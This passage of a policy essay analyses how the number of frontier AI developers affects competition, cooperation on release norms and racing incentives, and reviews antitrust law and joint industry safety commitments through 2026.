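This describes the situation three years later quite well, except that no monopoly has appeared. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra described competition among the leaders as fierce but expected economies of scale and scope to favour concentration later. They worried that the market might tip towards one developer, and that developers might merge or ally with their suppliers and customers. Their argument would be weaker if many more companies began setting capability records while the cost of doing so kept rising.

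They also noted in 2023 that self-improving models could change the market by giving a lasting advantage to incumbents that invest even more. That possibility is less remote now. Rijo reports that Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, doubt that the market will tip to a single winner. Search engines and social networks became dominant because each additional user made the service better for others, user data improved it further, and rivals could not undercut a price of zero. They find the first two effects weak in generative AI, and developers charge for their best models, so a newcomer can compete on price. Businesses also tend to use several providers at once. Some of these economists have advised Microsoft on competition cases, and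 Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research. Their argument against a single winner is convincing, but fixed costs still limit the number of leaders, as they do in soup and breakfast cereals, which also lack network effects.

#### Control of knowledge and of everything else

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use the economist David Teece's 1986 framework for explaining who profits from an invention. The framework first considers whether the inventor can keep the knowledge to itself. They think neither patents nor secrecy will let AI developers do this for long. It then considers whether rivals can get the complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention to make money from it. They list six: computing infrastructure, the ability to serve models to many users, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks,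 private training data, and improvement from users' data. They expect a few companies to supply the models and newcomers to build applications on top, as software developers do in smartphone app stores, because incumbents control these assets tightly.

The short lags behind the frontier support their view of knowledge. Anthropic is a harder test of their view of the other assets, because it was founded in 2021 and reached the frontier without owning a large cloud business. It had to make deals with companies that do. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and both of them and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. These infrastructure owners let a newcomer in because they could profit from it. The argument from complementary assets would fail if developers without such partners took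 the lead and kept it.

Azoulay and colleagues thought that one "rogue" technology giant might prevent this concentration by giving its models away to hurt its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but Meta has since put its best model behind an API. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, none of them giants, have done more to keep strong open models available. Alibaba fits the description better and has invested in Moonshot and Z.ai.

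### The commoditisation thesis

Grogan (March 2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that pretraining a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. Open models have caught up for most tasks, he writes, so models are becoming a commodity that customers buy from the cheapest supplier. He expects profits to move to companies that build applications. He points out that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 but performed better because OpenAI put more effort into post-training.

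He also thinks that circular financing made frontier training look more necessary than it was. A cloud company invests in a developer, which spends the money on that company's servers. The cloud company earns revenue, and the developer's spending helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and its stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion by February 2026.

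Grogan's cost argument is weak because it compares DeepSeek's $6 million, which covers only the final pretraining run of V3, with Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for a frontier run. Moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning also doesn't remove the fixed cost. Reflection probably spent more compute on reinforcement learning for Beam than on pretraining it.

If models were commodities, developers of closed models would have to cut their prices until they earned little more than the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's accounts since March show the reverse. Its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* (2026). According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter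 revenue by about $600 million, which is less than 4 per cent. But demand for Claude has exceeded the available computing power, which helps to keep prices up, so a better test of whether models are commodities will come when chips are plentiful.

His point about financing is better supported. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs of $34 billion went to Microsoft, one of its main investors, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), which relies on a leaked statement. In November 2026, Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the business partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares.

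Even if Grogan is right, more companies would not necessarily compete at the frontier. Commoditisation would increase the number of followers, but it would also lower prices, so leaders would have less revenue to recover their training costs and fewer of them could survive.

### A small premium frontier

Matsuoka expects the market to divide in roughly this way and compares it to the market for luxury cars. A few closed developers would sell to customers who need the best model for work such as long autonomous tasks or new science. Open models would do routine programming and drafting at a price the closed developers cannot match. By 2030, a frontier training run would cost several thousand times as much as reproducing the previous frontier's capabilities, up from about 40 times in 2026.

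If each leader paid for one $18 billion run a year and had no other fixed costs, three leaders would need 3² × $18 billion, or $162 billion a year, from premium customers. Five would need $450 billion. Including research costs would raise these sums considerably.

Matsuoka also finds that newcomers pay more to serve customers. Incumbents own chips that they have already written off, so they can set prices that cover little more than electricity and maintenance. A company that bought new chips in 2026 faced 3.2 times the incumbents' cost per unit of data moved from memory. How fast a chip can move that data largely determines how fast it can generate text. Matsuoka projects that the gap will narrow to about 1.9 times in 2027 and then widen again as incumbents write off newer chips. Leading developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, benefit only if the chips' owners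 pass the savings on.

The division into two markets depends on premium prices staying high while the price of ordinary use collapses. If customers sent most requests to cheap models and forced the leaders to cut prices in proportion, the premium market could not pay for frontier training. It would also count against Matsuoka's argument if closed developers kept most of the routine work. He gives a 25 per cent probability to a crash caused by commoditisation, 25 per cent to an oligopoly of companies that rent out older chips, and the remaining 50 per cent to three other scenarios. These probabilities are his own judgements, not outputs of the economic model.

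### Developers that don't need to make a profit

All these arguments concern companies that must eventually cover their costs from sales, and many developers don't have to yet. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. Safe Superintelligence has no product. While investors pay, more developers can train large models than customers could support. Nvidia and Alibaba can also use a model to sell chips or cloud computing, and never need to recover its cost directly.

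Governments can also keep developers going. Matsuoka puts government computing centres in a separate category because they need not cover their costs from sales. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing's city government provides 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies and that several other Chinese cities have similar programmes. Beijing's subsidy is about $14 million, enough under favourable assumptions to pay for one training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the city divides it among many firms. Other groups train models mainly for research, as BigScience did with BLOOM and the Swiss institutes did with Apertus.

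The free-entry formula therefore sets no upper limit on how many organisations can release a capable model. Organisations that don't depend on selling access also have less to lose by publishing their weights. If a developer publishes its weights and later goes bankrupt, people who downloaded them can keep using the model.

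## How the number of developers affects agreement on release

As the number of developers grows, a release norm becomes more necessary, because any one of them might publish what the others withhold, but also harder to establish, because each developer has more rivals to trust. A norm about a known capability has to include more developers than one about new capabilities, because it must also cover those that follow the leaders.

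### Why one exception is enough

Suppose that ten developers can each train a model with some dangerous ability, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent. It is 14 per cent with three developers and 79 per cent with thirty. For thirty developers to be as safe as three, each would have to bring its own chance down to about 0.5 per cent.

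*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that a group can take an action more often than it should even when all its members want to serve the common good. If they judge the action's effects differently and each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. Companies also earn money from releasing models, which should make this problem worse.

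*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions. The winner has probably paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower, and a sensible developer could do something similar. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects agents who ignore their own fallibility.

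Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a developer's tests give the right answer 80 per cent of the time. A good result makes the odds 4 to 1 that the model is safe. If the developer then learns that two rivals ran equally good, independent tests on equivalent models, got bad results and held back, the odds become 4 × ¼ × ¼, or 1 to 4, and the developer should hold back too. But it has to know why its rivals are waiting, because a company that keeps its weights private to protect its sales provides no evidence of danger.

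Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). A norm against publishing what most other developers would withhold applies this principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a good reason to reject it as a general rule, but a weaker objection to a narrow norm about open weights, because a developer that waits can still publish its weights later but cannot take them back once they are published.

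#### When decisions are not independent

Developers read the same research, hire from each other and face many of the same laws, so their decisions tend to be correlated. They also differ in how much they favour open release. Both facts change the calculated chance that they all agree on release.

| Assumption | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, 5 per cent each | 14% | 40% | 79% |
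| Half the time nobody would publish, otherwise 10 per cent each | 14% | 33% | 48% |
| All decide the same way, 5 per cent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One developer at 50 per cent, the rest at 5 | 55% | 68% | 89% |

In the second row, each developer still has a 5 per cent chance of publishing on average, but the chance that at least one publishes can never exceed 50 per cent. If all developers made the same decision, their number would not matter. In the last row, a developer with a 50 per cent chance of publishing adds as much risk as 13 or 14 cautious ones, so the number of developers matters less than whether one of them believes in open release.

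The chance of at least one release also rises with the number of decisions each developer makes. If three developers each face four dangerous capabilities, they make twelve decisions rather than three, and the chance rises from 14 to 46 per cent.

By June 2026, at least seven developers had passed GPT-5 Pro's old record. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of publishing its model's weights, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 30 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and two of the seven, Z.ai and Moonshot, had already published their weights.

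### How patient rivals have to be

Economists have studied when rivals can keep to a common restraint, because cartels depend on it. In the standard model of repeated price competition, *n* identical firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all the firms keep the price high, they split a monopoly profit M equally each period, so each earns M ÷ n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

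Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Keeping the price high is worth

(M ÷ n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M ÷ (n × (1 − δ))

and cheating is worth M. Restraint therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold rises more slowly if firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model, and punish cheating by returning to the ordinary Cournot output. With a straight-line demand curve, the threshold is (n + 1)² ÷ ((n + 1)² + 4n). The table lists both thresholds and the chance of a release from the simple calculation above.

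| Number of developers | Chance that at least one publishes | Lowest δ, price competition | Lowest δ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A period here is the time rivals need to notice cheating and respond. The shorter it is, the higher δ is and the easier these thresholds are to meet. For a company that values next year's dollar at 80 cents, δ is 0.98 if rivals respond within a month, and the price model then allows restraint among as many as 54 firms. If rivals need two years, δ is 0.64 and the model allows restraint between only two firms.

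The chance that competition will end also lowers δ. If rivals respond within a month, but each month there is a 10 per cent chance that one company wins the market permanently, the limit falls from 54 firms to eight. So a fairly large number of developers could keep to a norm if they noticed violations quickly and expected to go on competing. But many developers now say that AI may soon speed up its own development, and a company that believes a lead could become permanent has less reason to care about future cooperation.

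A high enough δ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every firm expects the others to undercut it, its best response is to undercut them too, however patient they all are. Restraint therefore also requires firms to expect it of each other, and a norm can create that expectation.

### Experiments with two to five firms

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier laboratory experiments on Cournot markets and reports a new series with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Participants play the firms and choose how much to produce. Restraint means producing less than the Cournot model predicts.

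*Two are Few and Four are Many* reports some collusion in groups of two firms. Groups of three tended to produce the amount the model predicts. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that amount, and some came close to the output of a perfectly competitive market.

More time may not be enough for larger groups to collude. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, markets that were very competitive in the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the 1,200-round experiment and got the same result with two firms. With four, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Cournot prediction.

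*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises other studies, most of which found more collusion when there were fewer firms. Fouraker and Siegel (1963) found slightly more collusion with two firms than with three. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) also found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part. The difference between two and four firms is therefore better established than that between two and three.

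The theory does not predict such a sharp change, because going from three firms to four raises the threshold for quantity competition only from 0.57 to 0.61. More likely, participants have trouble coordinating. With two firms, each can respond directly to the other's behaviour, but in a group of four, a firm that punishes one cheat also hurts the two that behaved well.

The results from Fonseca and Waichman come from treatments in which participants could not talk to each other. AI developers can talk, publish policies and criticise particular rivals, so a group of four or five might do better than the experiments suggest. Companies also have much more at stake than people in a laboratory. The experiments are decent evidence that a norm among many rivals will not form on its own, but they do not show that four is the limit for AI developers.

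### How withholding a model differs from fixing a price

Four differences affect how far these results apply to release.

- *Who gains.* A cartel makes its members richer. A developer that withholds a model loses sales, while most of the people it protects are outsiders. It needs some other reason to join, such as legal liability or fear of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry.
- *How visible cheating is.* Everyone notices a public release on the same day, whereas a developer can train a stronger model or use it internally for months without outsiders knowing. A norm about release is therefore easier to monitor than one about the pace of research.
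- *What punishment does.* Rivals can answer a price cut with cuts of their own and later raise prices again. If they answer a dangerous release by releasing similar models, they add to the danger, and they cannot restore secrecy once the weights are public. The game repeats only with the next capability, when the others may refuse to wait for a developer that cheated.
- *How alike the firms are.* The model assumes identical firms with the same profits to lose. A university or a company that makes its money from chips or cloud computing loses little if the others stop cooperating.

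The price model therefore fits best where a few similar companies sell API access and decide when to offer a new function, but poorly where they want a developer with a different business to keep its weights private.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) is an early model of several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

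Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can just overtake it by choosing safety s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to it. The second team stays back only if s is at most Δ ÷ e, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ ÷ e, or 1 if that is lower, without being overtaken.

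The number of teams affects the lead, although it is not in this formula. If each team's skill is random and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average lead is 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is 0.33 with two teams and 0.09 with ten. At the highest enmity, e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 91 per cent with ten.

Two close rivals can still race harder than ten teams with a clear leader. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.05 between two teams gives a safety level of 0.1, while a lead of 0.3 in a field of ten gives 0.6. Few companies have held the AI capability record, but this is only partly reassuring because many of their leads have been tiny.

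In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield looked at the conditions for cooperation rather than the number of teams. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate if they trusted each other to do so, gained a lot from joint cooperation, lost little by cooperating alone, gained little by defecting alone, and would all suffer if nobody cooperated.

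A numerical example shows how these conditions interact with the number of developers. In this example, a developer gets 10 points if everyone is cautious, 8 if it alone is not, 4 if nobody is, and 0 if it is cautious while a rival is not. A single careless rival is enough to spoil the cooperative outcome. Caution is then worthwhile if the developer is more than 67 per cent confident that all its rivals will be cautious. If it is 90 per cent confident in each rival and they decide independently, its confidence in all of them is 73 per cent with three rivals and 66 per cent with four. So four developers would cooperate, but five would not. With 95 per cent confidence in each rival, up to eight developers would cooperate.

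#### Newer models with more than two developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms puts a larger share into speed and raises the chance of a catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

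The effect of adding resources also depends on the number of firms. If there are few, giving each more computing power may make development safer, because they can do more safety work alongside their research. Limits on computing power could therefore make development less safe in a small industry.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race through a "takeoff period", in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Gan adds up the monthly rate of danger over the takeoff to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^−H, so an H of 1.39 means 75 per cent. In his model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers H by at least

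N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's chances of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because each lab has more rivals it could take the prize from. With Gan's values, a month's delay has to lower H by 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

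| Situation | Share of compute on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their compute on research. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, but the direction depends partly on the table's assumption that adding a lab does not increase the total danger if all labs keep the same pace. If each additional lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to compete for the prize peaks at three labs, and individual labs may slow down as more join.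 The total risk still rises in each case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

With three labs, halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab would achieve. Making it less valuable to come first could therefore help as much as having fewer labs.

Gan also examined what happens if one of three labs slows down alone to the pace of the common rule. The other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This is only 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If one lab slowed down only slightly, with the prize Gan assumes, a single rival would slow down too, two would not change their pace, and three would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, as they expect rivals to slow down if one firm makes a credible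 commitment to do so.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. This seems to contradict the case for withholding AI models, but Gan's model covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control. It leaves out criminals who use published AI models and foreign rivals who learn from them. Openness could therefore slow the race but also make misuse easier.

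#### What two-firm models add

Several recent models of the AI race include only two competitors, so they cannot show what a third would change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the race as one between the United States and China and lists the omission of other players as a limitation. Two-competitor models can still show what else affects cooperation.

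*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for the leader to pause and let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A norm could determine which outcome occurs in that range, because neither firm would have to act against its own interest to follow it.

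The firms in this game care only about their own losses. Harms to the public, such as fraud, would restrain them much less than a disaster that put them out of business.

Restraint is harder when a firm can conceal new capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams take more risks the more they know about each other's capabilities. In their model, teams decide only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react later, which gives them a reason not to cheat. Developers do react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide, provided developers learn of each other's progress in time to respond.

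Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, deal directly with the timing of release. Two firms can each release a model now or test it first and release it later. If only one releases now, it gets a bigger share of the later market. Take the case in which the two models are either both safe or both dangerous, testing is perfect, and a dangerous release costs a firm as much as a safe one earns. Their formulas then give these results for an early firm that ends up with 70 per cent of the market:

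| Probability that the models are dangerous | What would maximise joint profit | What competing firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Both release now | Both release now |
| 50 to 55% | Both wait | Both release now |
| 55 to 58% | Both wait | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects |
| Above 58% | Both wait | Both wait |

Competition causes premature release in the second row, and sometimes in the third row through fear of missing out. If the early firm got 90 per cent of the market, the limits of 55 and 58 per cent would rise to 58 and 64 per cent. Premature release is also more likely when the models are more similar.

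Firms can also release too little. When testing is unreliable, a firm may wait for its rival to release first and learn from what happens, so a delay does not always show concern for the public.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a race. In each round, a player could develop safely, advancing one step at a cost, or unsafely, advancing one and a half steps but raising the risk of a setback. Falling behind led players to choose the unsafe option. The level of risk made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected it to. If companies behave similarly, the developer most likely to break a release norm is one that is falling behind, even when there are few developers.

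*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends this game to more than two companies, with language models playing the companies. The results could reveal something about how the models behave, but they are poor evidence of how rival companies would act.

### When one follower ignores the norm

Even if one developer always publishes its weights, agreement among the others can still delay release, and the expected delay is longer when there are fewer leaders. Suppose this developer publishes four months after the leaders reach a capability, which was Epoch AI's figure for the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. If each leader has a 5 per cent chance of publishing immediately, the expected delay before anyone publishes is 3.4 months with three leaders, 2.4 with ten and 0.9 with thirty.

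How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the danger. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time if the leaders give them early access, but a hospital with old equipment may need years. A short delay also does little about a danger that has no good defence. In such cases, a norm would have to include the follower. Leaders could offer it something in return, such as early access to safety research, or governments could pressure it. This may be hard if the follower is determined, but it means persuading one developer rather than coordinating thirty.

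### Whether common rules protect incumbents

If only a few firms write the rules for release, they might write them to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, raised this objection in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports Gomez's view that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere had itself agreed on common practices with OpenAI and AI21 in 2022. The Civitas Institute relays a broader argument that barriers protecting incumbents do the same damage whether mergers or regulations create them.

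Safety standards could create such a barrier. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from July 2026, points out that a company which helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Fixed evaluation costs would also weigh more heavily on developers with smaller training budgets. A $5 million evaluation would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a $700 million training run, but more than a third to the cost of a $14 million run. A $14 million run is enough to train a model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

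Exempting smaller developers would remove much of this burden, but they are often the followers that a norm about a known danger has to cover. Tying the duties to a specific dangerous ability, rather than to company size or total compute, would at least spare developers whose models lack that ability. Public standards and cheap evaluations by independent bodies would make it harder for incumbents to misuse the rules.

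Companies' motives are hard to infer from their behaviour. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Firms that want to keep out competitors would support them too. A better test is whether the rules also burden the incumbents, for example by delaying their own most profitable releases.

### What competition law allows

Restraint is stable when there are few firms, cheating is detected quickly and the response to it is credible. The same conditions make price-fixing stable, so a meeting at which three leading developers agree to postpone their models can look much like a cartel to a competition authority.

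In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements among competitors to fix prices or reduce output as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an agreement to slow AI development could count as one to restrict output or innovation.

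A safety motive may not be enough to make an agreement on release legal under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to prevent dangerous construction, because the Court did not accept that competition itself could be the danger.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning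 diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The case shows that limits on technical progress can break the law without any agreement on prices, although it involved holding back a safer product rather than delaying a dangerous one, as AI developers would.

| What developers might do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Decide separately to withhold a model | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
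| Share technical details of threats and weaknesses | Unlikely to cause concern if they leave out prices, customers and plans | Generally lawful with similar limits |
| Set common testing standards | Rule of reason, with partial protection by statute | Usually lawful if the process is open and transparent, and nobody has to comply |
| Agree on release dates or the pace of development | High risk | High risk unless the agreement meets the conditions for an exemption |

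The statute in the third row, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and work on standards under the rule of reason, but Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The European guidance also fits release norms poorly, because a standard that developers don't have to follow would not stop them from publishing.

Developers can legally follow each other's example as long as each decides for itself. The experiments tested this kind of silent cooperation, and it failed with four or five firms. An explicit agreement would be more stable, but it is legally much riskier. Developers can also lawfully ask a government to impose a rule on all of them, which would bind even those that did not want to join.

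#### Which American guidance still applies

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines for collaboration among competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central. The guidelines had described "safety zones", types of cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, but they had not issued one by July.

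A 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information is still useful to developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that it covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not necessarily coordination on capabilities, the pace of development or the timing of releases. So two developers could probably warn each other about a new way to misuse their models, but the statement would give them little reassurance if they also agreed to delay those models.

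The Department of Justice will also review a proposed arrangement if companies ask it to. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly and keep making their own business decisions. Joint testing fits that advice better than a shared release schedule does.

Restricting a release can itself raise antitrust concerns. AI Central cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act because only its members get access to a powerful security model. Shared investors can add to these concerns. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, so it gains less from taking Anthropic's customers. This could help the two cooperate on safety, but it also gives authorities more reason to suspect collusion.

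#### Proposed exemptions and objections to them

In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes these as discussions of joint limits on the pace of development and reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

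The companies do not all agree that they need a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three had been discussing safety for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. Those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety rather than a slowdown, so both companies could be right about the law.

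Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect incumbents from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for sharing information and developing tests, but it does not settle whether rivals may jointly delay their products. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also had doubts.

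Another proposal, from the International Center for Law and Economics, would protect joint research below a market share of 25 per cent, the same limit that the European Union uses in its exemption for research by competitors. Du roughly estimated that OpenAI alone had 34 per cent of the market for running models in early 2026. If the limit applied to the collaborators' combined share, it would protect small developers but not the leading ones, whose agreement matters most for new capabilities.

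Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower antitrust exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This would make it safer for developers to warn each other, but as described, the exemption would not let them agree on when to release a model. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill by late November, though lawmakers hoped to do so by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

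## Release practice and joint commitments since 2024

Since 2024 the leading American developers have joined several joint safety arrangements without waiting for an antitrust exemption. These arrangements cover areas such as testing, security and outside review, but none sets release dates or limits the pace of development.

### Who has joined what

The widest arrangement dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their own limits. The UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In February 2025 it added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) noted a significant increase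 in Chinese companies among the signatories.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose six members in 2025 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Companies have a more practical reason to sign the European Union's code of practice, because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other developers must show this another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that Meta had declined to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

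The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The companies will meet to agree on standards. They did not agree on a common auditor or method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

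| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum (2025) | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral, Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai, MiniMax | Yes | No | No | No |
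| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi | No | No | No | No |
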